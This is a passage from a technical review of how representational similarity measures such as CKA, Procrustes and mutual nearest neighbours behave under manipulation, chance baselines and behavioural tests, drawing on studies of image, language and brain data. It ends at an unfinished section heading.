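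The theorem has a corollary for classification. Suppose a flat boundary separates the inputs in $S$ from the rest, as is roughly true in the last layers of a good classifier. If the rest are shifted parallel to the boundary, it still separates the two groups with the same margins for any $c$, but CKA still tends to the limit in the theorem as $c$ grows. The two representations could therefore suit the same linear classifier equally well and still have a CKA near zero.

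Davari and colleagues tried this on artificial data first. They drew 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and another 10,000 from a cube beside it, then moved the second cube away in a random direction. Linear CKA quickly fell below 0.2; the theorem's limit is about 0.11. They then recorded the representations of 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images at the last layer before the output of a convolutional network of the kind in the layer-matching test. A linear classifier sorted these with about 91 percent accuracy. Moving one class in a direction that crossed none of the classifier's boundaries brought CKA down to nearly 0, although a single linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90 percent accuracy. Moving a single image could also make CKA very low, but it had to be moved much farther.

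They also looked for the opposite error, a high score for networks that differ. They compared a network trained on correct labels with one trained on random labels and with an untrained one. In the first layers, CKA averaged over five seeds was fairly high for both comparisons, though the filters looked nothing alike and the layers were not equally useful for classification when tested with probes. The filters are weak evidence that the representations differ, because quite different filters can arrange a set of images in much the same way, and CKA compares only that arrangement. The probes are better evidence, but these networks are not altered copies of one another, so nobody knows how similar their first layers are.

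### Changing the score while accuracy holds

In the theorem someone moves the points by hand. Davari and colleagues also let an optimiser find its own way of changing CKA. They took a trained network and continued training it with two goals: to reproduce the original network's outputs, and to reach a chosen table of CKA scores between its own layers. The quantity to minimise was

$$L_{\text{outputs}} + \lambda\sum_{i,j}\ln\cosh\left(M_{ij} - M^{\text{target}}_{ij}\right),$$

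where $M_{ij}$ is the CKA between layers $i$ and $j$. The weight $\lambda$ fell whenever accuracy on held-out images dropped too far and rose otherwise. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, before and after.

| Network and measure | Before | First and last layer made similar | All layers made similar | All layers made dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, linear CKA | 85.9 | 85.4 | 85.5 | 85.4 |
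| Convolutional, RBF CKA, width 0.2 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.4 | 85.3 |
| Convolutional, RBF CKA, width 0.4 | 85.9 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 81.7 |
| Convolutional, RBF CKA, width 0.8 | 85.9 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 84.3 |
| Vision Transformer, linear CKA | 88.7 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 85.2 |

Most changes lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. The exceptions are all in the last column, so making layers less similar without losing accuracy seems harder than making them more similar. On images with added noise, blur or fog, the convolutional networks altered with linear CKA averaged between 65.5 and 66.0 percent accuracy, compared with 66.0 for the original. The optimiser could also make the table of scores look like a Christmas tree or a goblin while accuracy stayed at or above 85.3 percent. It also made the tables of wide networks look like that of a thin one, removing their blocks of similar layers, and accuracy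 changed by at most 0.6 points.

In the network whose layers had all become similar, part of one class now lay far from everything else in the last hidden layer. This is the same change that the theorem uses, although the optimiser was not instructed to make it.

The altered networks' activations did change, and two layers that both contain the same distant group of points do have something large in common, so CKA isn't necessarily wrong about these networks. But the score is not a reliable basis for inferring what a layer contributes. A high CKA between the first and last layers would normally suggest that the layers between them add little, which is false in the altered networks.

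### Nonlinear kernels

The theorem covers linear CKA only. In the experiment with the two cubes, RBF CKA also fell below 0.2 when the kernel was wide, but it didn't change when the width was 0.2 times the median distance. The narrow kernel would give a score of almost 1 to any two clouds of this kind, related or not, so the unchanged score isn't evidence that it works better. Points in a 1,000-dimensional cube are nearly all about 13 units apart, and at that distance the narrow kernel gives a similarity of about four millionths, so each point is similar only to itself. Davari and colleagues also regard this kernel width as much less informative than larger ones.

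They suggest that the theorem might extend to other kernels, since a kernel is an inner product in some implicit space, and one could look for changes to the representation that act as translations in that space. However, the RBF kernel places every input at distance 1 from the origin of its implicit space, so no point can move arbitrarily far. An outlier changes one row and one column of the kernel table, where no entry exceeds 1, so it has little effect among thousands of inputs. The outlier problem is therefore specific to linear CKA, but moving a large group of points or retraining the network can mislead both linear and RBF CKA.

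### Building a match from noise

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, did the reverse by changing the data to reach a chosen score. They started with a table of random numbers and adjusted it step by step until its similarity score with a recording from a monkey's brain was close to 1. Then they checked what information the synthetic dataset contained. They used recordings from five experiments. In two of these, the animals watched coloured moving dots and had to attend to either the colour or the motion, and a linear classifier can tell from the neurons which one they were attending to. If a high score means that two systems hold the same information, the classifier should do as well on the synthetic data as on the recording.

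Datasets optimised to resemble recordings from the frontal eye field, a region at the front of the brain, reached scores near 1 on linear CKA or plain linear regression, but the classifier still did worse on them than on the neurons. Testing the regression on held-out conditions and penalising large weights did not reliably solve the problem. There was also no common threshold for a good score. For a recording from the prefrontal cortex, the score at which a dataset held 90 percent of the information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. With Procrustes, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, that score was about 0.5 for the prefrontal recording and 0.8 for the frontal eye field.

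The order in which the synthetic data captured the recording's principal components explains this. The strongest component always came first. Under Procrustes, the weaker ones followed soon after, while under CKA they appeared only when the score was already very high. Random data with the same variances as the neurons gave almost the same curves, so the order depends mainly on the variances and hardly at all on what the neurons encode.

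Cloos and colleagues also derived what happens when noise of equal variance replaces component $k$:

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}, \qquad \text{NBS} \approx \frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}, \qquad \text{Procrustes score} = 1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arccos(\text{NBS}).$$

NBS (normalised Bures similarity) is the cosine of the Procrustes angle. Suppose three components carry 70, 29 and 1 percent of the variance, and noise replaces the third. CKA is 0.9998, NBS is 0.99 and the Procrustes score is 0.91. CKA is higher than NBS because it gives less weight to the small component. The Procrustes score is lower than NBS because it uses the arccosine, which stretches the scale near 1 but doesn't change which of two pairs scores higher. This part of the Procrustes score's advantage over CKA therefore disappears in tests that only compare rankings.

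Optimising two scores at once showed that a high Procrustes score forces CKA to be high, but Procrustes can vary when CKA is high. The two scores have to agree only when CKA is almost exactly 1. In one example, CKA was 0.9998 while the Procrustes score was 0.91.

As Cloos and colleagues acknowledge, the order of the components depends on the optimiser as well as the measure. The main finding doesn't depend on that order, because one dataset with a near-perfect score and missing information is enough to show that a high score doesn't guarantee the information is present. The finding doesn't show whether real models of the brain also get high scores while missing information. In some cases the classifier did better on the synthetic data than on the neural recordings, which remains unexplained. Cloos and colleagues suspected that optimisation had removed noise, but deleting the weak components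 from the recordings did not reproduce the effect.

### Added noise, missing units and clusters

An older test adds dimensions that two representations don't share. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, built pairs of artificial representations from a common signal and separate noise, and varied how many dimensions were signal and how many were noise. As the share of noise grew, mean CCA fell steeply, SVCCA fell less, and PWCCA, which the paper introduced, hardly changed. The fall in mean CCA is easy to predict, since with plenty of inputs, 10 shared dimensions and 90 unrelated ones give a mean correlation of about 0.1.

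Whether 0.1 is too low depends on whether the other 90 dimensions matter. Morcos and colleagues had some evidence that in real networks such dimensions don't. They compared layers at different points in training and found that many CCA directions kept changing long after the network's performance had settled, while those that had stabilised early stayed stable. If performance doesn't depend on the directions that keep changing, there is good reason to use a measure that gives them less weight.

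Neuroscientists work with missing units because an electrode array or a scanner samples only part of a brain region. In *Using distance on the Riemannian manifold to compare representations*, Shahbazi, Shirali and colleagues (2020) simulated 1,000 response channels for each of two known structures taken from brain scans, then kept random subsets of the channels. A good measure should rate two subsets from the same structure as more alike than two from different structures. Their own proposal did this best, and linear CKA came second. They proposed the Riemannian distance $\sqrt{\sum_i \log^2\sigma_i}$, where the $\sigma_i$ are the eigenvalues of $G_1^{-1}G_2$ and $G_1$, $G_2$ are the two tables of inner products between inputs. The formula requires invertible tables, so it needs at least as many units as inputs. This makes it better suited to a brain scan with a few experimental conditions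 and thousands of channels than to a network layer with 512 units and 10,000 images.

A third test changes how points group together. *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (2026) compares a single cloud of 300 points in the plane with versions split into 2 to 12 clusters arranged on a circle. The measured difference should grow with the number of clusters. CKA barely responded. RTD-lite, a topological measure that tracks how points join into groups as a distance threshold rises, showed the difference shrinking, and the paper's revision of RTD-lite corrects this. But the expected order is also topological. Someone who cares about variance could defend a different order, because twelve clusters on a circle spread evenly in all directions, as the single cloud does, while two clusters lie along a line.

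### Do trained networks contain such shifts?

One could object that an optimiser can find strange representations that ordinary training never would. An image whose activations are 50 times larger than normal does sound far-fetched. Davari and colleagues partly accept this objection. They write that many applications may not involve the changes they study, and that they don't mean to cast doubt on earlier work with CKA.

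Something similar occurs in networks that no one has altered. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* finds that in very large image classifiers with a block of near-identical layers, most images have small values on the dominant principal component, but a few "dominant" images have values orders of magnitude above the median. These images had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer network and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its seed. A plain blue square activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs did.

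When one component carries nearly all the variance in both representations, linear CKA reduces to the squared cosine between the two first components. For these two networks, it therefore mostly compares a detector of blue backgrounds with a detector of white ones. Leaving out the most dominant 10 percent of images removed the block in all three training runs examined, and in one of them 1 percent was enough. Shifting a group of inputs together also lowers CKA much more effectively than shifting a single input. In the example with 10,000 inputs, shifting 1 percent of them together by only 5 times the typical norm lowers CKA to about 0.7.

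The networks don't seem to need the dominant component. Penalizing networks during training whenever the first component explained more than 20 percent of a layer's variance eliminated the block and made networks from different seeds more alike. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 went from 94.4 to 94.5 percent for the 164-layer network, and from 77.8 to 79.2 percent for a 56-layer network trained on 6 percent of the data. The penalty may have changed other things too, but the result supports Davari and colleagues' main contention that, in ordinary networks, linear CKA can depend mostly on a feature that has little to do with how well the network performs. The feature is still real, and detecting it might be useful to someone who wants to know what a network responds to.

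RBF kernels and a kernel that ignores the size of activations also respond to the dominant images, though the blocks are strongest with the linear kernel. How often the problem arises depends on training. The experiments used image classifiers that were large for their training sets. Randomly altering the colours of training images, starting from a network trained on other data, and using smaller batches each weakened the block. Researchers can check their own networks for the problem by recomputing CKA without the inputs that have the largest values on the first principal component.

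## Unrelated representations, where the score should be zero

Unrelated representations leave much less room for disagreement than an altered copy, where people can disagree about whether the alteration matters. If someone fills two matrices with independent random numbers, neither helps to predict the other, whether one cares about accuracy, distances or single units. A similarity measure should therefore give them a score of zero. The average score it gives to unrelated pairs in practice is its *null baseline*.

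Real activations with shuffled rows make a better test than random numbers. Given two representations of the same inputs, we can shuffle the rows of one, so that row 1 might hold one network's response to a dog and the other's response to a bridge. Shuffling preserves the distances, clusters and variances within each network and destroys only the correspondence between them, so any remaining similarity is due to chance. The test assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they include many frames from each of several videos, the shuffle has to keep each video's frames together.

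### How far from zero the scores are

If no unit in $X$ has anything to do with any unit in $Y$, one might expect linear CKA to be close to zero. But correlations in a finite sample are never exactly zero, and CKA squares them and adds them up. Gröger and colleagues calculate the total for $n$ inputs and layers with $d_x$ and $d_y$ units, where all units are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1. Let $C_{ab}$ be the sample covariance between unit $a$ of $X$ and unit $b$ of $Y$. Its average is zero, but its average square is not. Expanding the square gives $n$ from the products of activations, $-2$ from the cross term with the sample means, and $+1$ from the means themselves:

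$$\mathbb{E}\,C_{ab}^2 = \frac{n-2+1}{(n-1)^2} = \frac{1}{n-1}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|C\|_F^2 = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}.$$

CKA divides this total by the norms of the two covariance matrices within the networks. Gröger and colleagues treat each norm as growing like $\sqrt{d}$, which gives a baseline of order $d/n$. This works only for layers much narrower than the number of inputs. With eight times as many units as inputs it would give 8, and CKA can't exceed 1. The covariances within each network also contain chance correlations, and for Gaussian data the average squared norm is $d + d(d+1)/(n-1)$. For two layers of equal width, the baseline is therefore about

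$$\frac{d^2/(n-1)}{d + d(d+1)/(n-1)} = \frac{d}{n+d}.$$

Two unrelated representations with 768 units each get a CKA of 0.43 on 1,000 inputs. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for $n$ inputs and representations of widths $d_x$ and $d_y$ as $1/\sqrt{(1+n/d_x)(1+n/d_y)}$, which reduces to $1/(1+n/d)$ when both widths equal $d$.

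For mutual $k$-nearest neighbours, the average score between unrelated representations is $k/(n-1)$, regardless of their width. Each input has $k$ neighbours among the $n-1$ other inputs, so each neighbour in $X$ has a chance of $k/(n-1)$ of also being a neighbour in $Y$. The table compares these baselines with those of other measures, calculated from their definitions for independent Gaussian data with 768 units in each layer.

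| Measure | Baseline | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | $d/(n+d)$ | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | $d/(n-1)$, if $d < n$ | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Linear predictivity, scored on the inputs used for fitting | $d/(n-1)$, if $d < n$ | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Mutual $k$-NN, $k = 10$ | $k/(n-1)$ | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| RSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RSA has no baseline problem because its correlation coefficient subtracts the average from each table of distances before comparing the tables. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, Procrustes scores also rose with width, while PWCCA scores approached their maximum once there were about as many units as inputs. SVCCA scores hardly changed, but the simulations reduced every representation to a fixed number of components, whereas the usual rule of keeping 99 percent of the variance lets that number vary.

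Trained networks are rarely as spread out as Gaussian noise. For shuffled activations the average CKA has an exact formula that makes no assumption about their distribution. Averaged over all shuffles, each diagonal entry of $XX^\top$ meets the average diagonal entry of $YY^\top$, and each off-diagonal entry meets the average off-diagonal one. Centring makes both tables sum to zero, and the result is

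$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffles}}\,\text{CKA} = \frac{\sqrt{\gamma_X\gamma_Y}}{n-1},$$

where $\gamma$ is the effective dimension that appeared in the theorem about moving points, computed from the sample. If both layers have an effective dimension of 16, the baseline with 1,000 inputs is 0.016, however many units they have. Width therefore matters only as far as it raises the effective dimension. It seems to do so in practice. Gröger and colleagues compared image models of different widths within two families, using the same 1,024 images, and the score needed to beat chance correlated at 0.88 with the combined width of the two models.

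### The best of many layer pairs

Researchers often don't know which layers of two models to compare, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. This inflates the score even if each comparison is sound. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers. If the comparisons were independent and each had a 5 percent chance of passing a threshold by luck, at least one would pass in 99.9 percent of cases. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces the effective number of comparisons but doesn't remove the problem.

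Gröger and colleagues prove that if chance scores have mean $\mu$ and their upper tail falls off at least as fast as that of a normal curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest score among $M$ pairs is on average at most $\mu + 3\sigma\sqrt{\ln M}$. In their simulations with unrelated models, the highest CKA was systematically larger for models with 128 layers than for models with 2.

The size of this effect depends on $\sigma$, which can be very small. For independent Gaussian data with 768 units and 1,000 inputs, the standard deviation of CKA across shuffles is only about 0.0008, so the best of 144 pairs scores roughly 0.002 higher by chance. In real networks, differences in baseline between pairs are probably a larger problem. Layers differ in effective dimension, and the pair with the highest baseline tends to get the highest score. With 1,000 inputs, the baseline is 0.2 for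 two layers that each have an effective dimension of 200, but 0.016 for two layers that each have an effective dimension of 16.

### Calibration by shuffling

To correct both kinds of inflation, Gröger and colleagues measure the baseline instead of deriving it, so the same procedure works for any similarity measure:

1. Compute the score $s$ of the real pair.
2. Shuffle the rows of one representation and compute the score again. Repeat this $K$ times; they recommend at least 200.
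3. Sort all $K+1$ scores, including the real one, from lowest to highest. The critical value $\tau$ is the score at position $\lceil 0.95(K+1)\rceil$, which is the 191st of 201 when $K = 200$.
4. If the highest possible score is 1, report $\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$.

A score at or below the critical value becomes 0, and a perfect score stays 1. If the pair is unrelated, the real score is equally likely to have any rank among the $K+1$ scores, so the calibrated score is positive at most 5 percent of the time.

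When the reported result is the best of many layer pairs, the calibration has to include the search for the best pair. Each round applies one shuffle to all layers of the second model, recomputes the whole table of scores and keeps the maximum, and the critical value comes from these maxima. Calibrating every pair separately and then taking the maximum still left some inflation in the simulations. But calibrating the maximum can miss a pair of layers with a low baseline and some real similarity if another pair scores higher by chance.

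Rescaling is necessary because width also inflates the scores of related representations. Suppose half the variance of every unit comes from a signal shared with the corresponding unit in the other network, and the rest is independent noise. With unlimited inputs, CKA would be 0.25. With 768 units and 1,000 inputs, it is about 0.576. Gröger and colleagues prove that it tends to 1 as the layers get wider while the number of inputs stays fixed. Subtracting the baseline of 0.434 gives 0.142, which is too low. Dividing that by $1 - 0.434$ gives 0.25, the correct value. The correction works this well because the noise is equally strong in all directions, which we can't expect in real activations.

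Gröger and colleagues tested the method on independent data with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 units, drawn from normal and heavier-tailed distributions. Calibrated scores stayed at zero, and false alarms stayed at or below 5 percent. To check that the correction didn't erase real similarity, they added a shared signal with 1, 5 or 10 dimensions and varied its strength. Detection improved quickly as the signal got stronger. When the noise overwhelmed the signal, raw scores were still around 0.4 to 0.6, while calibrated scores fell almost to zero.

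Shuffling doesn't correct for every uninteresting source of similarity. Even untrained networks can score above the shuffled baseline, because they receive the same inputs.

### Do large models converge?

The correction matters for the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024. The hypothesis holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learned from images and another from text. Part of the evidence was that similarity scores between vision and language models rise with the language model's capability. But more capable models also tend to be wider and deeper, and each score was the highest found across all layers.

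Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 images and their captions from Wikipedia. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models, with between 0.19 and 8 times as many units as inputs. For each measure, they correlated the language model's capability with its similarity to the vision models.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
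| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (one vision family only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual $k$-NN, $k = 10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual $k$-NN, $k = 100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement, and call this the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, since networks with the same overall arrangement must also agree on neighbours. Comparisons between video and language models showed the same pattern.

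The results are good evidence that much of the trend in CKA came from model size. They are weaker evidence that model size explains the whole trend, since a correlation of 0.45 is not zero. All 204 pairs also scored significantly above chance on both CKA and mutual $k$-NN, so calibration removed most of the trend but not the similarity itself. The fall in debiased CKA's correlation from 0.65 to −0.01 is hard to explain, because debiased CKA already averages about zero on unrelated pairs and calibration should change it little.

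Mutual $k$-NN barely changes after calibration because its baseline was only about 0.01. This rules out chance as the explanation for its trend, but the neighbourhoods could still agree for some reason other than a shared model of reality. Gröger and colleagues also argue that models don't agree on the distances between neighbours, because RBF CKA with a very narrow kernel fell to zero after calibration. But such a kernel makes each input similar almost only to itself, as in the experiment with the two cubes, so it could miss agreement about distances.

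### Debiased CKA and the effect of noise

CKA has a high baseline mainly because of the diagonals of the two tables of inner products. A diagonal entry is an input's inner product with itself, which is never negative and usually large. Shuffling moves these entries around but always matches diagonal with diagonal, so they add to the score even if the representations are unrelated. *Debiased CKA* removes them. It sets the diagonals to zero and replaces ordinary centring with a version that allows for the missing entries. For a table $A$ with a zero diagonal, the entries off the diagonal become

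$$A^U_{ij} = A_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_l A_{il} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_l A_{lj} + \frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{l,m}A_{lm},$$

and debiased CKA is the cosine between the two corrected tables. It can be negative, whereas ordinary, or *biased*, CKA cannot.

In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) compared biased and debiased CKA on random data. They kept one matrix at 1,024 inputs by 1,024 units and widened the other from 10 units to 250,000. Biased CKA rose steeply, while debiased CKA stayed near zero. The formula for unequal widths predicts that biased CKA will rise from 0.07 to 0.71. It would get close to 1 only if both matrices had many more units than inputs.

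They then compared two image classifiers with brain scans of people looking at 720 images. Biased CKA was only slightly higher for matched scans than for shuffled ones, and for magnetic recordings of brain activity, matched and shuffled data scored the same. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data and slightly positive for the matched scans. Only the debiased version showed the known pattern that early visual regions resemble early layers and later regions resemble later layers.

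Murphy and colleagues suggest that biased CKA partly responds to structure typical of brain data. The formula for shuffled pairs gives a simpler explanation, in which only the effective dimensions of the two representations matter. This also fits their observation that random data scored higher than shuffled scans, since random data are spread across more dimensions.

The same formula helps explain why adding noise can increase biased CKA. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, prompted a language model to imagine the scenes in 1,024 captions and averaged its internal activations over the text it generated. They compared these averages with an image model's representations of the matching pictures. The random noise they then added to the averages contained no information about the pictures, but it increased biased CKA and did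 not increase debiased CKA.

Noise can also lower CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that when two representations are identical except for strong irrelevant noise in one of them, CKA falls to at most the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the dimension of the clean representation and $n$ is the number of inputs. For 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, this is about 0.1. The two results are compatible because strong noise raises the effective dimension of the noisy representation and moves CKA towards the baseline for the pair, which may be above or below the original score.

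### Right on noise, wrong on real similarity

Murphy and colleagues took the zero on random data as evidence that debiased CKA no longer depends on the number of units. Chun and colleagues show that this doesn't follow. Debiased CKA corrects for a limited number of inputs, but not for the neurons that a recording misses. If the full populations have effective dimensions $\gamma_a$ and $\gamma_b$ and the researchers record $Q_a$ and $Q_b$ neurons, debiased CKA is approximately the true value multiplied by

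$$\sqrt{\frac{Q_a}{Q_a+\gamma_a-1}\cdot\frac{Q_b}{Q_b+\gamma_b-1}}.$$

Multiplying a true value of 0 by this factor still gives 0, so a test on unrelated data can't reveal the error. Chun and colleagues therefore tested the measures on simulated populations with a known CKA of 1. With an effective dimension of 300 and 200 neurons recorded from each population, the factor is 0.40, so debiased CKA is about 0.40 instead of 1.

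Their own estimator also leaves out the terms that pair a neuron with itself, and it scored close to 1 even with few neurons. They confirmed this on recordings from two monkeys by comparing separate sets of electrodes in the same brain region, where the true similarity should average 1. Both older versions of CKA scored much too low, while the new one scored close to 1. This correction is less necessary for an artificial network when every unit can be read out.

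Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, attribute the underestimate to mixing among the principal components. With few neurons, the sample's weaker components mix together and no longer match those of the full population, which lowers both CCA and CKA. Their method estimates and reverses this mixing, assuming that the components' variances follow a decaying power law, but it can recover only the stronger components.

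A measure can also pass a null test while being insensitive to real differences. In the three-pattern example, calibration would hardly change the CKA of 0.99995 after the deletion, because the baseline is close to zero when one pattern dominates and there are many inputs. Calibration also doesn't stop a single outlier from dominating the score. A measure that returned 1 whenever two representations were significantly more alike than shuffled ones, and 0 otherwise, would rarely fail a null test, but it would give all 204 pairs of vision and language models the same score.

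### Centered kernel distance

The corrected versions of CKA still have some bias, because CKA divides by a square root of estimated quantities. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for the squared Procrustes distance. Their paper, from November 2026, studies a distance that avoids the division. Let $K$ and $H$ be the centred tables of inner products for the two networks, each divided by its number of units, and let $\langle K, H\rangle$ be the average product of their corresponding entries. The squared *centered kernel distance* (CKD) is

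$$\text{CKD}^2 = \langle K,K\rangle + \langle H,H\rangle - 2\langle K,H\rangle .$$

Each term has an unbiased estimator that leaves out pairings of an input or a neuron with itself. The variance of the estimate is at most on the order of $\text{CKD}^2\,\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon = 1/n + 1/d_x + 1/d_y$. The complexity of the inputs doesn't affect this rate, so natural images don't necessarily require far more data than simple patterns.

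The formula also shows why collecting more inputs without recording more neurons helps little. With 100 inputs and 100 neurons from each system, $\varepsilon$ is 0.03. Increasing the inputs to 10,000 lowers it only to about 0.02, while 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons from each system lower it to 0.003. Xiong and colleagues recommend keeping the numbers of inputs and neurons about equal. In a comparison of four artificial networks and six sets of recordings from monkeys, balanced samples ranked the similarities about as well as or better than samples with ten times as many inputs but few neurons, or ten times as many neurons but few inputs.

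Xiong and colleagues object that finding a zero point by resampling, as Gröger and colleagues do, doesn't correct for unrecorded neurons. But they still recommend a permutation test or a similar method for deciding whether their own distance, CKD, is really zero, because the usual way of estimating the uncertainty fails at zero. A distance of zero means that two systems have the same table of inner products. For unrelated systems, $\text{CKD}^2$ is $\langle K,K\rangle + \langle H,H\rangle$, which depends on how strong the activations are. Doubling all the activations in one network changes its distance from every other network, so CKD lacks the invariance to uniform scaling that Kornblith and colleagues required. Xiong and colleagues name this as a limitation and do not claim that CKD is better than other measures.

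## Differences in behaviour as the standard

Comparing unrelated representations tests only the bottom of a measure's scale. People mostly want to compare networks that have a lot in common, and to know whether the remaining differences matter. One way to decide is to look at behaviour. Two representations that support different behaviour should get a lower similarity score than two that support the same behaviour. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues found little work on whether scores follow this rule. Ding and colleagues tested this in 2021 on language and image models, starting with two simpler tests.

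### Changing the seed and deleting components

The seed test is the comparison of BERT layers described earlier. PWCCA fails it, CKA does best and Procrustes comes between them.

To test how sensitive similarity measures are to lost information, Ding and colleagues took the last layer of a BERT model, which has 768 units, and deleted its principal components one at a time, weakest first. They then measured how accurately a probe could classify sentences as expressing a positive or negative opinion from the remaining components. Accuracy was 80 percent with all components, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They counted a distance as large if it exceeded the average distance between networks trained from different seeds.

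| Measure | Components deleted before the distance passes the threshold | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Under CKA, a copy with only about 23 of its 768 directions left is as close to the original as a network trained from another seed. This happens because CKA weights strong components much more heavily than weak ones, as in the three-pattern example.

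PWCCA passes its threshold first, even though that threshold is high. But as with CCA in that example, this result depends on counting each deleted direction as a correlation of zero.

### From two tests to a rank correlation

Ding and colleagues then replaced these pass-or-fail tests with a procedure that works for any distance $d$ and any behaviour $f$ that one can express as a number, such as accuracy on a task:

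1. Collect a set of representations that differ in some respect, for example in seed or depth.
2. Choose the representation with the highest accuracy as the reference, $A$.
3. For every representation $B$ in the set, compute the difference in behaviour $|f(A)-f(B)|$ and the distance $d(A,B)$.
4. Report the rank correlation between the two lists.

The procedure uses the most accurate representation as the reference because two poor models with the same accuracy may make different mistakes and have very different representations. If one of them were the reference, a small distance between them would wrongly count as correct.

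Even a good measure's correlation with $f$ should be well below 1, since the measure has to respond to every important difference and $f$ captures only one. Ding and colleagues therefore look for measures that correlate consistently with many behaviours. They applied the procedure to four groups of tests, with 30,480 comparisons in all. The table gives Spearman correlations, averaged over layers where there are several.

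| What varies | Behaviour | Comparisons | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: layer, pretraining seed | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 120 | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| BERT: layer, pretraining seed | Probe: positive or negative opinion | 120 | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| BERT: deleted components, pretraining seed | Probe: positive or negative opinion | 140 × 5 layers | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
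| BERT: fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on HANS | 100 × 12 layers | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Smaller BERT: both seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 100 × 8 layers | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Smaller BERT: both seeds | Accuracy on numbers | 100 × 8 layers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Image network: layer, seed | Probe: 100 kinds of object | 70 | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| Image network: layer, seed | Probe: house numbers | 70 | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
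| Image network: seed | Accuracy on 19 kinds of corrupted image | 1,900 × 14 layers | 0.060 | 0.057 | – |

PWCCA has no results for the image networks because their layers have more units than there are images. For the corrupted images, two entries in the paper's summary table seem to be swapped, so the values here come from the paper's appendix.

The highest correlations are weaker evidence for a measure than they seem. In the first two rows, probe accuracy depends mainly on depth, so a formula that recovered only a layer's position would do well. In the deletion row, accuracy falls as more components are deleted, so a formula that only counted the remaining directions would probably also do well.

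The HANS row is a harder test. HANS is a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. A model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. In the subset used here it doesn't, although the two sentences use the same words, as in "the judge thanked the actor" and "the actor thanked the judge". The 100 models started from the same pretrained BERT and learned the task from the same ordinary sentence pairs, with different seeds. They perform about equally well on ordinary pairs, but their accuracy on this subset ranges from 0 to nearly 60 percent.

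Ding and colleagues recorded the representations on ordinary sentence pairs, yet the distances correlate with accuracy on HANS. So the way a model represents ordinary sentences gives some indication of how it will handle unusual ones. In layers 6 and 7, the correlations for all three measures are between 0.62 and 0.66. In the last layer, the correlation is 0.574 for PWCCA and 0.465 for Procrustes, but only 0.192 for CKA. Resampling the models 2,000 times showed that from layer 8 on, PWCCA's lead over Procrustes and Procrustes's lead over CKA are statistically significant.

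Every measure does badly on the remaining rows. The correlations for antonyms are weak, and those for numbers are indistinguishable from zero in most layers. For images with altered contrast, Procrustes has a correlation of −0.225, so networks closer to the best one by this measure tended to differ more from it in accuracy.

### Why the seed test and HANS disagree

PWCCA fails the seed test and comes first on HANS because it is sensitive to changes of seed. In the seed test, any response to such a change counts as an error. On HANS, only the seed varies, so a measure can succeed only by responding to it. Ding and colleagues conclude that some of the sensitivity to seeds that looked like a fault reflects real differences in function.

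The two tests also change different seeds. A new pretraining seed changes the starting point of the whole network, and many faint components may differ for no important reason. The HANS models share their pretrained weights, so their faint components start out identical and differ only because of fine-tuning. This may be why a measure that gives weight to faint components does well on the HANS test.

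In the tests on antonyms and numbers, both seeds vary and the correlations are lower, as we would expect if this explanation were right. But accuracy also varies less on those tests than on HANS, which makes any correlation harder to find. Ding and colleagues mention both possibilities but cannot distinguish between them with their data.

### How strong the case for Procrustes is

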